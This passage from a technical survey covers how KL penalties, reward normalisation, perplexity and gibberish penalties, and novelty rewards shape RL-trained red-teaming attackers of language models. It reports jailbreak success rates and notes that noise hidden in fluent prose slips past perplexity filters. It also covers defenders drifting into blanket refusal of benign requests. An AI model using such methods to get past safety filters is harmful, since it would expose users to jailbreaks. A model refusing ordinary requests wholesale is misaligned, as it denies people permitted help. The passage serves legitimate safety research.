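Putting k3 in the reward is worse. Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse with both models at every coefficient from 0.05 to 1. They suggest high bias and variance as the cause, and the table shows the source of the bias. When a token has become a tenth as likely as under the reference, k3 is 6.70, so subtracting it from the reward makes the token even less likely. k1 is negative there, so subtracting it adds a bonus that makes the token more likely again. Some programs remove this bonus by setting negative estimates to zero. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency,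 and regularization* (2023) describes the AlpacaFarm implementation, which does this to reduce variance but biases the penalty as a result.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Training is usually stable, but the penalty is no longer the intended one. The correct gradient for reverse KL multiplies the gradient of a text's log-probability by −log r, while k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − r. The two multipliers nearly agree when r is close to 1 and diverge sharply elsewhere. For a gibberish token with log r = −10, the correct multiplier is 10, while GRPO's is just under 1, its upper limit. For a token to which the reference gives 50% and the trained policy 0.1%, the correct multiplier is −6.2 and GRPO's is −499.

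Shah and colleagues show that this is the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token. Forward KL did little to prevent gibberish in the three-prompt example, so an attacker trained with GRPO's usual penalty may be much less protected against it than one would expect from the coefficient. A defender's developers might welcome the stronger pull toward old behaviour, but the largest corrections are erratic because they come from tokens the defender rarely samples.

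*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves that the two remaining options, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss, both give the correct gradient on average, as long as the samples come from the current policy and the whole text counts as a single action. Computing k2 separately for each token and adding up the results loses part of this equivalence, because the gradient for an early token ignores the later departures from the reference model that the token leads to.

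The practical differences are moderate. Shah and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics and found that k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss throughout. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology, while for Llama it was 16% and 4%. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* compared k2 with k3 in the loss and found that k2 kept the model closer to its reference and made rewards less variable. Neither group trained an attacker. Their tasks had checkable answers, and training gave their policies little incentive to write gibberish, so the choice of estimator could matter more in red teaming.

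All these results assume that the current policy wrote the samples it is trained on. Large training runs often use texts from a slightly older version of the model instead. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO's gradient is then biased for a further reason. The remedy is to weight each sample by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older version was. In joint training, this problem arises when an attacker trains on its own stored attacks, but not when old attacks are replayed to the defender, since they are only its input and it writes new replies.

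### Coefficients that aim at a target

Designers seldom know in advance which β will produce a suitable policy. Ziegler and colleagues therefore let the program adjust β during some of their runs to reach a chosen KL divergence. After each batch, the rule is

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the policy has moved further than the target allows, pulling it back, and falls when the policy has moved less. A single batch can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. This slow response keeps noise in the KL estimate from causing large swings in β, but an attacker that discovers a kind of gibberish that earns high reward can keep producing it for a while before β rises enough to counteract the reward.

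A target is easier to interpret than a coefficient because it does not depend on the scale of the reward, but it is still an average. An attacker could meet a target of 10 nats by changing all its prompts moderately, or by writing one string that diverges from the reference by 200 nats in 5% of its attempts and following the reference in the rest. The rule also lowers β whenever the attacker's KL is below the target, even if it already writes good prompts, and a lower β reduces the penalty for gibberish.

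Developers can track the measured KL during training whether β is fixed or adaptive. A very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. For an attacker, it could also mean that training has overcome the reference model's refusals, so developers would need to read some of the attacker's prompts to tell which.

### Why coefficients from different papers do not compare

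Self-RedTeam uses a fixed coefficient of 0.01. Perez and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, but these numbers have a different meaning. Their loss was

α · KL penalty + (1 − α) · A2C loss

so raising α strengthens the penalty and also weakens the reward signal. What matters is the ratio α/(1 − α), which comes to 0.43, 0.54 and 0.67. Moving α from 0.3 to 0.4 looks like an increase of a third, yet it raises the ratio by 56%.

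Coefficients of 0.43 and 0.01 are not directly comparable when the rewards differ. Perez and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the classifier's probability that a reply was inoffensive. Their attacker received a reward of 0.69 when the classifier was 50% sure the reply was offensive and 4.6 when it was 99% sure, with no upper limit in principle. Text without a question mark received a reward of −3. Self-RedTeam instead adds fixed rewards or penalties for harm, refusal, format and, for the attacker, keeping the original request's intent. The range also matters when judges give bounded scores. A scale from −1 to 1 doubles every difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so a β of 0.01 on the wider scale is equivalent to 0.005 on the narrower one.

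The size of the penalty also depends on whether the program sums or averages it over the tokens in a prompt. If an attacker always writes the same fluent 20-token prompt, and the reference gives it an average log-probability of −2.5 per token, the KL divergence is 50 nats. At a coefficient of 0.43, the penalty is about 21 if summed and 1.1 if averaged. The reward for a reply that is almost certainly offensive is 4.6, so only the summed penalty would prevent the attacker from collapsing to this one prompt.

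In the objective that Zhang and colleagues set out, GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by length, so the division doesn't change their balance within a text. But it gives each token of a short text more influence on the update than each token of a long one.

### What normalisation does to the balance

Most programs also normalise rewards, as GRPO does within each group, to keep updates at a steady size. Without normalisation, training can stall when rewards vary little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the KL-penalised objective shrinks toward zero as the variance of the penalised reward does. How normalisation affects β depends on whether the program applies it before or after the penalty.

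GRPO normalises the reward alone and adds the penalty at its original size. Recall the group of four attempts that earned 1, 0, 0 and 0, where the success received an advantage of 1.73. Had the judge given the best attempt only 0.1, its advantage would still be 1.73, because the standard deviation falls tenfold along with the score. The penalty has not shrunk, so it now counts for a tenth as much relative to the original reward. In units of that reward, the effective coefficient is

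β_effective = β · (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

which gives 0.43β for the first group and 0.043β for the second. If all four scores are equal, only the penalty acts. An attacker that nearly always fails will therefore spend most of its groups moving back toward the reference. When one attempt scores slightly higher, perhaps through an error by the judge, the attacker moves toward it as if it were a complete success.

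PPO-type programs and Self-RedTeam subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising. Normalisation then scales both by the same factor, so β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. If the whole batch shares one standard deviation, the optimal policy also stays the same. But when rewards vary little, most of the remaining variation comes from the penalty, and normalisation scales that variation up to a standard deviation of one.

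A defender might earn 1 for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one, with β at 0.01. If the total log-ratio varies between replies with a standard deviation of 20 nats, independently of safety, the penalty has a standard deviation of 0.2. When half the replies are safe, the penalty accounts for about 4% of the variance in the penalised reward. Its share rises to half when 99% are safe, and to 91% when 99.9% are. Updates to a defender that rarely gives harmful replies then mostly move it back towards the reference. This could help restore abilities that training has damaged, though with k1 much of the penalty's variation is sampling noise.

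Liu and colleagues normalise the attacker's and defender's advantages separately and found this critical for training one model in both roles. Suppose the defender usually wins, so that its rewards average 0.8 and the attacker's −0.8. If the program normalised both roles together, nearly every attack would fall below the shared average and nearly every defence above it. The model would learn to make its attacks less likely, including the better ones. Separate normalisation compares attacks only with other attacks and replies only with other replies. Within each role, the penalty's weight relative to the reward stays at 0.01. But the two roles can have different standard deviations, so a nat of departure by the attacker may affect the shared weights more or less than a nat by the defender.

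### Three departures at the same coefficient

A coefficient is easier to judge when it is converted into the penalty for particular behaviours. The example table below uses β = 0.01, rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a penalty that the program sums over tokens and subtracts before normalising. The last column shows the penalties at a much larger coefficient.

| Behaviour | KL divergence | Cost at β = 0.01 | Cost at β = 0.43 |
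|---|---|---|---|
| Always writing one 20-token gibberish string, at 10 nats a token | 200 nats | 2.0 | 86 |
| Always writing one fluent 20-token prompt, at 2.5 nats a token | 50 nats | 0.5 | 22 |
| Always refusing a benign request that the reference refuses 1% of the time | 4.6 nats | 0.046 | 2.0 |

Ten nats per token is close to the 10.8 that picking evenly from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give. At β = 0.01, an attacker whose gibberish always works gets 1 − 2.0 = −1.0 after the penalty, the same as if it stayed at the reference and always failed. If the reference succeeds even occasionally, gibberish is the worse option. Spreading the output evenly over 1,000 equally unlikely strings would reduce the KL by only 6.9 nats, which would add 0.07 to the reward.

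The fluent prompt's penalty is a quarter as large, and the prompt is better than constant failure if it succeeds more than 25% of the time. This coefficient therefore discourages gibberish but doesn't stop the attacker from settling on a single readable prompt. Under GRPO's order of normalisation, it might not even stop the gibberish. If rewards in a group had a standard deviation of 0.2, the effective coefficient would be 0.002 and the penalty for the 200 nats would be only 0.4, even with a correct gradient.

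Refusing incurs a small KL penalty because the reference model already refuses occasionally. The defender only has to make refusals a hundred times as likely, and most of the penalty comes from the few words that determine whether it refuses or answers. If the reward measures only safety, the gain from refusing offsets the penalty once refusing raises the chance of a safe verdict by 2.3 percentage points.

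At a coefficient of about 0.43, the penalty for blanket refusal would equal the full difference in reward between success and failure. Self-RedTeam applies the same coefficient to the attacker, so an attacker that settled on one fluent prompt would then receive a penalty of 22, eleven times the most it could gain. Liu and colleagues keep β at 0.01 and rely on the part of the reward that covers harmless requests to discourage blanket refusal.

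## Perplexity and gibberish penalties on the attacker

A KL coefficient low enough to let an attacker learn may be too low to keep its prompts readable. Hong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. At that setting, an attacker that always writes the same 20-token gibberish string, with a KL of 10 nats per token, receives a penalty of only 0.2, while the reward for a successful attack is up to 1. Designers therefore often add a separate term that scores each prompt's readability, using a language model's probabilities, a gibberish classifier or a judge with a rubric.

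### What perplexity keeps of the KL penalty

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the negative log-probability is 6.9 nats in total and 1.73 per token. The perplexity is e^1.73, or about 5.6, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over 5.6 tokens at each step. If the last token had a probability of one in a million instead, the perplexity would be 100. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give any text a perplexity of 50,257.

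To see how this relates to KL divergence, split the logarithm in the KL formula into its two terms:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = − Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y) − [ − Σ_y π(y) · log π(y) ]

The first sum is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the reference assigns to the attacker's prompts. The expression in square brackets is the attacker's entropy, which measures how widely the attacker's probability is spread across prompts. KL divergence is therefore cross-entropy minus entropy. Jaques and colleagues separated the same two parts in their chatbot work.

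A penalty on the reference's log-probability keeps the cross-entropy and drops the entropy. The objective becomes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · { R(y) + β · log π_ref(y) }

This is a weighted average of the values in curly brackets, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The best policy therefore always writes the text with the highest value, unless several texts tie. In the earlier example with three prompts, the attacker switches from one prompt to the next at the same values of β as under KL, but now stops writing the previous prompt entirely. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised attacker still writes the plain question 29% of the time, while the attacker with only a log-probability penalty never does.

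The difference between a KL penalty and a cross-entropy penalty grows when many prompts work equally well. Suppose a thousand prompts succeed equally often and the reference model gives each a probability of 10⁻¹². An attacker that always writes one of them and an attacker that uses all thousand evenly both have a cross-entropy of 27.6 nats, so a cross-entropy penalty does not reward variety. KL divergence subtracts the attacker's entropy, so it is 6.9 nats lower for the second attacker, which adds 0.69 to that attacker's reward at β = 0.1.

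The difference between the two penalties grows with β. When β is very large, the KL penalty returns the attacker to the reference model, with the reference's full variety, while the log-probability penalty makes the attacker write only the reference's single most likely text, which will probably be short and bland.

### Summing or averaging over tokens

Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula above uses the sum. Choosing between them affects how long the prompts become and what an attacker can hide in them. The table below uses invented but plausible probabilities. Tokens in repeated text get a probability of about 90%, because language models are good at continuing a pattern.

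| Prompt | Tokens | Summed cost (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fluent question | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| The question plus 30 tokens of stock phrases | 40 | 45 | 3.1 |
| The question written ten times | 100 | 39 | 1.5 |
| A string of noise | 10 | 100 | 22,000 |
| The noise written ten times | 100 | 109 | 3.0 |
| The noise inside 90 tokens of fluent prose | 100 | 280 | 16 |
| A clear question in a language the model barely knows | 20 | 100 | 148 |

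A summed penalty grows with every token, so it favours short prompts and discourages elaborate scenarios, even well-written ones. An averaged penalty rewards padding and repetition. Adding thirty predictable tokens to the question cuts its perplexity from 20 to 3, and repeating a string of noise ten times gives it a lower perplexity than a question someone might ask.

The rest of the reward also affects the length of attack prompts. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that prompts grew shorter during training with *DiveR-CT*, a method that builds on the work of Hong and colleagues, whereas assistants trained on human preferences tend to write longer replies. The KL penalty in *DiveR-CT* is summed over tokens, which could favor shorter prompts, but with a coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 50 new tokens per prompt, it was probably too weak to be the main cause.

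### Gibberish classifiers

Hong and colleagues had reason to want something stronger than their KL penalty, because they also reward entropy with a weight of 0.01. The KL penalty already contains an entropy term with a weight of 0.001, so the total weight on entropy is 0.011, eleven times the weight on cross-entropy. In the optimal policy for these two terms, differences in log-probability between equally successful prompts are an eleventh of their size under the reference model. A noise string that is a trillion times less likely than an equally successful fluent prompt under the reference model is only about 12 times less likely under this policy. Since there are vastly more noise strings than fluent prompts, an attacker could end up writing mostly noise if noise worked. Novelty rewards increase this risk, because a new string of random letters resembles nothing the attacker has written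 before.

To fix this, they use a public classifier that gives the probability that a sentence is gibberish, and they subtract that probability, unweighted, from the reward. A gibberish prompt that always draws a toxic reply then earns 1 − 1 = 0 before the other reward terms, the same as a fluent prompt that never does.

They used the penalty only when attacking models that follow instructions, because they wanted prompts that looked like a user's requests. They did not use it in their other task, where the attacker adds words to the opening of a film review for the defender to continue. They found the penalty easy to satisfy, and most prompts ended up free of gibberish with every training method.

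The classifier has four categories: random characters, real words in a meaningless order, sentences with mild errors, and clean text. Zhao and colleagues use the same classifier but set a limit instead of subtracting a fixed penalty. On average, the probability that a prompt is not clean should stay at or below 0.1. A multiplier, λ, takes the place of the fixed weight and changes during training:

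λ_new = λ · exp( 0.2 · λ · (average probability of not being clean − 0.1) )

The multiplier λ starts at 1 and is capped. If the average is 0.4, the formula raises λ by about 6% in one update, not counting a small momentum term. If the average is 0.05, λ falls by about 1%. The attacker therefore gains little from improving prompts that are already clean enough, and can pursue variety instead. Zhao and colleagues treat the harmfulness of the reply the same way, with its own threshold and multiplier.

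They report that the limit works slightly better than a reward for clean text. One measure of variety in wording was 0.834 with the limit and 0.811 with the reward, at nearly the same attack success rate. With only three runs of each and standard errors of about 0.02, the difference could be due to chance. Like a KL target, the limit applies to an average, so an attacker could meet it by writing pure noise in a tenth of its prompts and clean text in the rest.

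A prompt can pass these classifiers and still be something no user would write. The gibberish classifier checks whether a sentence is well formed, and several examples that Zhao and colleagues print from their own and earlier methods are grammatical but absurd. One, from a run of Hong and colleagues' method against Llama 2-chat, asks for help with griffons on a porch and a set of car tyres. The safety classifier rated the reply 98% likely to be toxic.

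### Fluency as part of a judge's score

A general-purpose model can assess more than sentence structure. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask GPT-4.1 to rate each attack prompt from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the objective (f), compliance with the assigned strategy (c), and coherence and fluency (h). The prompt's score is

P = f · (c + h) / 200

A fluent prompt that is entirely unfaithful to its objective scores zero, because the faithfulness rating f multiplies the other two ratings. Fluency affects the score less, because it is added to compliance before the multiplication. A prompt rated 10 for both faithfulness and compliance scores 1 if it is perfectly fluent and 0.5 if it is not fluent at all. Multiplying all three ratings would be stricter, since incoherent text would then always score zero. In practice the ratings are probably correlated, since a judge is unlikely to rate an incoherent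 prompt as faithful.

This fluency score has half the weight of the score for the defender's reply in the attacker's reward. The program normalises the two scores separately within each group of attempts, so a gap between 9 and 10 for fluency can count as much as a gap between 0 and 10.

The attacker also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. The prompts were readable, though most relied on a few fictional or professional framings. In one experiment with an added entropy bonus, however, the bonus dominated training when its maximum weight went from 0.1 to 0.15, and the prompts became incoherent.

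### Reasons for wanting natural attacks

The usual reason for these penalties, given by Perez and colleagues, is that the failures found should resemble those users may run into. Zhao and colleagues partly tested whether the penalties achieve this. They measured how many short word sequences the generated attacks shared with harmful queries from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset they describe as expert-written. The untrained attacker scored 0.170 (higher means more overlap), DiveR-CT's trained attackers scored between 0.053 and 0.070, and those trained with Hong and colleagues' method scored about 0.04. The untrained attacker succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so it isn't a practical choice for red teaming. But training took the prompts a long way from human wording, even with a KL penalty and a gibberish classifier in place.

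Readable prompts also let people check the toxicity classifier. Against Llama 2-chat, Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts whose replies their classifier counted as toxic. One prompt was a question about the most important thing a child can do for a parent. The model replied that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier gave this reply an 85% chance of being toxic. A reader can see that the answer is silly and the classification doubtful. If the prompt had been a string of symbols, it would have been much harder to tell what had gone wrong.

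The obvious objection to penalising unnatural text is that the developer may never find prompts that a real adversary would use, since someone trying to extract dangerous instructions will paste in whatever works. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. One of their attackers learned to send unfinished sentences to Dolly, an instruction-following model, which tended to continue the text instead of treating it as a request. A stricter fluency penalty might have hidden this weakness. Zhao and colleagues respond by classing the search for illegible strings as adversarial attack, which aims only at success, and reserving red teaming for finding a wide range of failures. That definition is reasonable, but a deployed model is still exposed to adversarial attacks as well as the failures that red teaming looks for.

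Training a defender on fluent attacks does not guarantee protection against the fluent attacks that people write. The Do-Anything-Now benchmark consists of jailbreak prompts collected from the wild, which are readable but unlike everyday requests. The best defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against their fluent attacker gave harmful replies to 24.0% of these prompts, compared with 1.7% of the prompts in WildGuardTest, another safety benchmark. They suggest that their attacker's narrow range of styles may explain the gap.

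#### Perplexity filters

A developer can filter out prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold before they reach the model. If such filters are common, adversaries have to write fluently, and an attacker trained to write fluently imitates them better. This argument holds for prompts that are pure noise, which have perplexities in the thousands and are easy to reject. It is weaker when noise is only part of the prompt. In the table, a noise string inside fluent prose has a perplexity of 16, lower than the 20 of an innocent question, so any whole-prompt threshold that rejected the first would also reject the second. A filter could instead score short stretches of text, but it would then wrongly flag passwords, chemical names and lines of code.

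Fluent attacks are harder to filter. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained in 2026 write ordinary paragraphs, such as a request for help with a thriller, and their best single-turn attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 about 79% of the time on both benchmarks. A filter strict enough to block such prompts would presumably also block many novelists' requests. This is an inference from the style of the prompts, since the experiment tested them against the model, not a filter. If it is right, passing a filter is a poor reason to keep rewarding greater fluency, because moderately fluent prompts would already pass.

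The objection about real adversaries also depends on whether the model has a filter. Without a filter, unnatural text is a realistic threat, and red-teaming with an attacker penalised for writing it will underestimate the risk. If there is a filter, the most direct approach is to include it in training and give no reward for prompts it blocks. The attacker would then learn what gets past the actual defence, including any unnatural text the filter misses.

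#### Transfer and training data

Natural attacks may also transfer better between models. A persuasive story relies on something many models have learned from similar data, while a strange token sequence may rely on an accident of one model's weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a single-turn attacker against GPT-4.1 and tested it on three smaller models not used in training. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded 61% to 69% of the time against them, compared with 79.5% against GPT-4.1. These results fit the argument but don't establish it, because the researchers trained no comparable attacker without the fluency score and the KL penalty.

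The last reason is that developers reuse successful attacks to train defenders. Zhao and colleagues paired successful prompts with refusals, mixed them with twice as much ordinary instruction data, and fine-tuned the model they had attacked. The model became more resistant to harmful requests from other sources, generally without doing worse on standard tests. Training on prompts from DiveR-CT worked better than training on prompts from two earlier methods. Zhao and colleagues credit the wider coverage of the DiveR-CT prompts, but the experiment did not vary readability separately.

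Readable training data is still plausibly useful, because training a defender to refuse noise teaches it little about refusing a well-phrased request. But training only on fluent attacks gives it no practice with noise. A developer who expects both kinds of attack could train one attacker with a readability penalty and one without, and report their success rates separately, since a single average would hide which kind the defender handles badly.

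### Unusual text that is not gibberish

Perplexity depends on the model that measures it. A speaker of a rare dialect may write a clear request in which the reference model assigns low probability to every word, because its training data contained little of that dialect. Languages with few speakers have the same problem, and their words often break into more tokens, which raises a summed penalty further. In the table, the clear question in an unfamiliar language has a penalty of 100 nats, the same as the string of noise, and its perplexity is nine times that of noise hidden in English prose. Code in an uncommon programming language can get equally low probabilities.

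A penalty based on these scores steers the attacker toward standard English. The defender may be safest there if most of its safety training was also in English. For perplexity, using a reference model trained on more languages reduces the problem.

The gibberish classifier raises a similar concern because its mild gibberish category includes sentences with grammatical errors, and DiveR-CT counts everything except clean text toward its gibberish limit. Many real users make such errors, particularly in a second language, so a penalty meant to make attacks resemble users' writing can exclude some of that writing. A judge such as GPT-4.1 is better able to recognise a dialect or a programming language, but only if the rubric includes instructions to do so. If the rubric mentions only "fluency", the judge may score polished English higher.

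High perplexity can be a sign of success. Liu and colleagues found that attacks from Self-RedTeam had a perplexity of 24.74 under the base model, compared with 8.62 for attacks from an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. They interpret the higher perplexity as evidence that self-play led the attacker to novel strategies that the base model would rarely have produced.

In log-probability, the difference is 1.05 nats per token, so each token of a self-play attack was on average about a third as likely under the base model as a token from the other attacker. This is far from the 10 nats per token of random text, so the attacks cannot be mostly noise. Over a 100-token prompt, though, the difference adds up to 105 nats. With a coefficient of 0.01 on the summed log-probability, a perplexity penalty would have lowered the reward for each self-play attack by about one unit more than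 for an attack by the other model, discouraging what the authors value.

The figure could reflect either new ideas or clumsy wording. If it is a simple average over attacks, it could also come from a mixture in which 95% of attacks had a perplexity of 8.62 and the remaining 5% had a perplexity of about 330. Perplexity also doesn't measure variety, since an attacker that always wrote the same unusual sentence would score high too. The authors' count of tactics, which found a wider spread under self-play, is better evidence for their interpretation.

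## The attacker's coefficient: success, variety and readability

Lowering the KL coefficient usually makes an attacker's prompts succeed more often but also makes them more alike. The clearest measurements of this trade-off are from 2022, when Perez and colleagues trained the same attacker at three KL coefficients.

### Three penalty strengths

The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the defender was a chatbot built on the same model. Before fine-tuning, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on most of those 18,444 questions, then used the fine-tuned model both as the starting point for reinforcement learning and as the reference for the KL penalty.

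The team measured variety with Self-BLEU. BLEU is a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences a sentence shares with a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's own questions as the references, so a higher score means more repetition. The team compared each question with 1,000 others from the same attacker and kept the closest match. They also measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique. In the table, the second column gives the weight of the penalty relative to the reinforcement learning loss.

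| Source of the questions | α/(1 − α) | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | – | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned attacker (the reference) | – | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Trained at α = 0.4 | 0.67 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Trained at α = 0.35 | 0.54 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Trained at α = 0.3 | 0.43 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | – | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

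At α = 0.4, the attacker's success rate is about five percentage points higher than its reference's, and it loses almost no variety. Most of the loss comes between 0.4 and 0.35, where Self-BLEU rises by 27.5 points. The last reduction in α raises success by nearly 15 points but Self-BLEU by only 5, because little variety is left by then.

A developer mostly wants to find different failures, and lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 helps only slightly with that. Multiplying the success rate by the share of unique sequences gives a crude index of varied successes, which is 8.4 at α = 0.4, 9.2 at 0.35 and 9.9 at 0.3. The index rose by 17% while the success rate tripled.

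The attacker at α = 0.3 still wrote readable English. Perez and colleagues print eleven of its questions, chosen at random. All eleven begin with "If", and eight contain the word "invisible", which appears in 78% of the full set. A few are clumsy, but none is gibberish. The repetition was probably worse than the scores suggest, because the team removed exact duplicates by sampling until it had enough unique questions.

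The KL penalty may be only partly responsible for the readable English. The team also penalised text without a question mark, froze the first 64 of the model's 80 layers, and sampled each token only from the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. They report no run without the KL penalty, so the separate effects are unknown.

A method that takes less compute than reinforcement learning did about as well as the most heavily penalised attacker. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, given examples of questions that had already worked, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. Its questions were themselves offensive more often than the penalised attacker's (36.1% against 13.5%), and the smaller model was more varied to begin with. Still, reinforcement learning seems worth the extra compute here only when the penalty is low enough to cause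 repetition.

### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Perez and colleagues added the KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single question. The reasoning is that the reference model writes varied text, so an attacker kept close to it will too, but each step of this argument has weaknesses.

The reference model's variety may come mostly from prompts that fail. Perez and colleagues measured Self-BLEU over all questions, successful or not. Zhao and colleagues, who trained a much smaller attacker based on GPT-2, measured variety only among successful prompts. Their untrained attacker's few successes were close in meaning, with an average distance of 0.018, even lower than the 0.031 for an attacker trained only on reward and a KL penalty. The untrained attacker's wording was far more varied, so its successes seem to have been many phrasings of a few ideas.

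Staying near the reference also allows an attacker to narrow to one theme. Suppose 1% of the reference's questions are about being invisible, and the attacker raises that share to 78% while keeping the relative probabilities of the questions within each group. Its KL divergence is

0.78 · log(0.78/0.01) + 0.22 · log(0.22/0.99) ≈ 3.1 nats

By comparison, an attacker that always writes the same fluent 20-token prompt has a KL divergence of about 50 nats from its reference model. The penalty strongly discourages repeating one prompt but barely discourages writing different prompts about the same subject.

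The tilted policy shows how quickly a theme can take over. If every question within the theme earns D more reward than every question outside it, then

log [ s / (1 − s) ] = log [ q / (1 − q) ] + D/β

where q is the theme's share under the reference and s its share under the tilted policy. Take q = 1% and D = 2.5, which in Perez and colleagues' reward is roughly the difference between a reply with a 10% chance of being offensive and one with a 93% chance. The theme's share is then 30% at β = 0.67, 51% at 0.54 and 78% at 0.43. These inputs are invented, and chosen so that the last share matches the real one. They show that a modest change in the coefficient can turn a common theme into the dominant one even if training works perfectly.

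Training often falls short of that optimum, usually by producing too little variety. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a small GPT-2 attacker with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, using a toxicity reward and a KL penalty. The attacker ended up writing nearly the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked in 98% of attempts against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google assistant.

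Always writing the same prompt is very unlikely to be the optimum if the coefficient was 0.1, the value in the paper's main runs with another method. The most likely of the three prompts it lists, a ten-word request, has a log-probability of −26 under the reference policy. Always writing that prompt would incur a penalty of 2.6, but the maximum reward for an attack is 1. The attacker would do better by staying at the reference policy.

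A KL penalty cannot easily undo a collapse in which the attacker writes the same prompt every time. Every sample then gets the same reward and the same penalty, so none is better than the others and the update is close to zero, however large the penalty is. The penalty therefore has to act early, while the attacker still writes several kinds of prompt.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues tested whether tuning the coefficient β alone could make attacks both varied and successful. On the film-review task, with a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model as the attacker and another GPT-2 model as the defender, they tried values above and below their usual 0.001 and kept the rest of the objective the same. Heavier penalties gave more variety but fewer toxic replies, and no value did well on both. They plot the results but don't report the numbers.

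This isolates β better than most experiments, but they measured variety across every prompt written during training, about 100,000 per run, not only those from the final policy. A heavier penalty slows the attacker's movement away from the reference, so more of those prompts were written when it had barely changed. Some of the extra variety at high β may therefore reflect slower learning.

Their alternative adds two rewards for prompts that differ from those already written. One is based on Self-BLEU and compares wording. The other compares the angles between vectors that represent each prompt's meaning. Both have a weight of 1, the same as the toxicity score. An attacker that has written only one prompt would lose close to 2 units of reward by repeating it and gain at most 1 from the attack, so it would do better with a completely new prompt that failed.

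The novelty rewards change as the list of past prompts grows, so there is no single tilted policy for training to approach. When the attacker repeats a successful prompt, the novelty reward for it shrinks, and the attacker has to find a different one. A KL penalty with a fixed reference does not depend on past prompts, so it penalizes the thousandth copy of a prompt the same as the first.

In the film-review task, this method matched ordinary KL-penalised training on toxic replies and produced more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, it also succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps there because effective prompts are harder to find. They held β at 0.001 in these comparisons while adding both novelty rewards and an entropy bonus, so the comparisons don't show how β affects the results.

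Tested alone, the entropy bonus slightly improved success and variety of meaning but left Self-BLEU unchanged. Adding either novelty reward increased variety, and using all three terms increased it most. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as much as 2.0 also helped, but much less. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, but an attacker can still return to the same few ideas in different words.

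Hong and colleagues contrast the 196 successful prompts their method found against Llama 2-chat with a pilot study in which 16 people wrote 100 prompts in total and none succeeded. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the attacker's advantage was the number of attempts it could make. If the run produced 40,000 prompts, as their other runs against assistants did, about 0.5% of them succeeded, and at that rate the attacker would also find nothing in 100 attempts about 61% of the time.

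### Aiming for enough success

Maximising the toxicity score also separates attacks by differences that are of no use to developers. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two attacks that score 0.96 and 0.83, which a red team should treat as equally interesting. With Hong and colleagues' settings, the KL penalty and entropy bonus together act like a coefficient of 0.011. Under the optimal policy, the difference in score would then multiply the first attack's probability relative to the second's by about 136,000, on top of any effect of the reference and novelty terms.

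*DiveR-CT*, Zhao and colleagues' method, instead handles toxicity the same way it handles gibberish, with a threshold for the average score and an adjustable multiplier. This leaves the attacker more freedom to seek variety. The attacker starts from an instruction-following GPT-2 model and attacks a frozen copy of that model. Each run produces 512,000 prompts, and the results below are averages over three runs. Both variety scores cover only successful prompts, and higher scores mean more variety.

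| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Novelty rewards, toxicity weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
| Novelty rewards, toxicity weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |
| Novelty rewards, toxicity weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |
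| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 |

The attacker without novelty rewards loses nearly all its variety for an advantage in success of less than two percentage points, about the size of the standard error. Success and variety conflict much less than Perez and colleagues' sweep suggests. Much of the variety lost in that sweep was probably avoidable, because the reward included nothing for finding a second kind of question once the first one worked.

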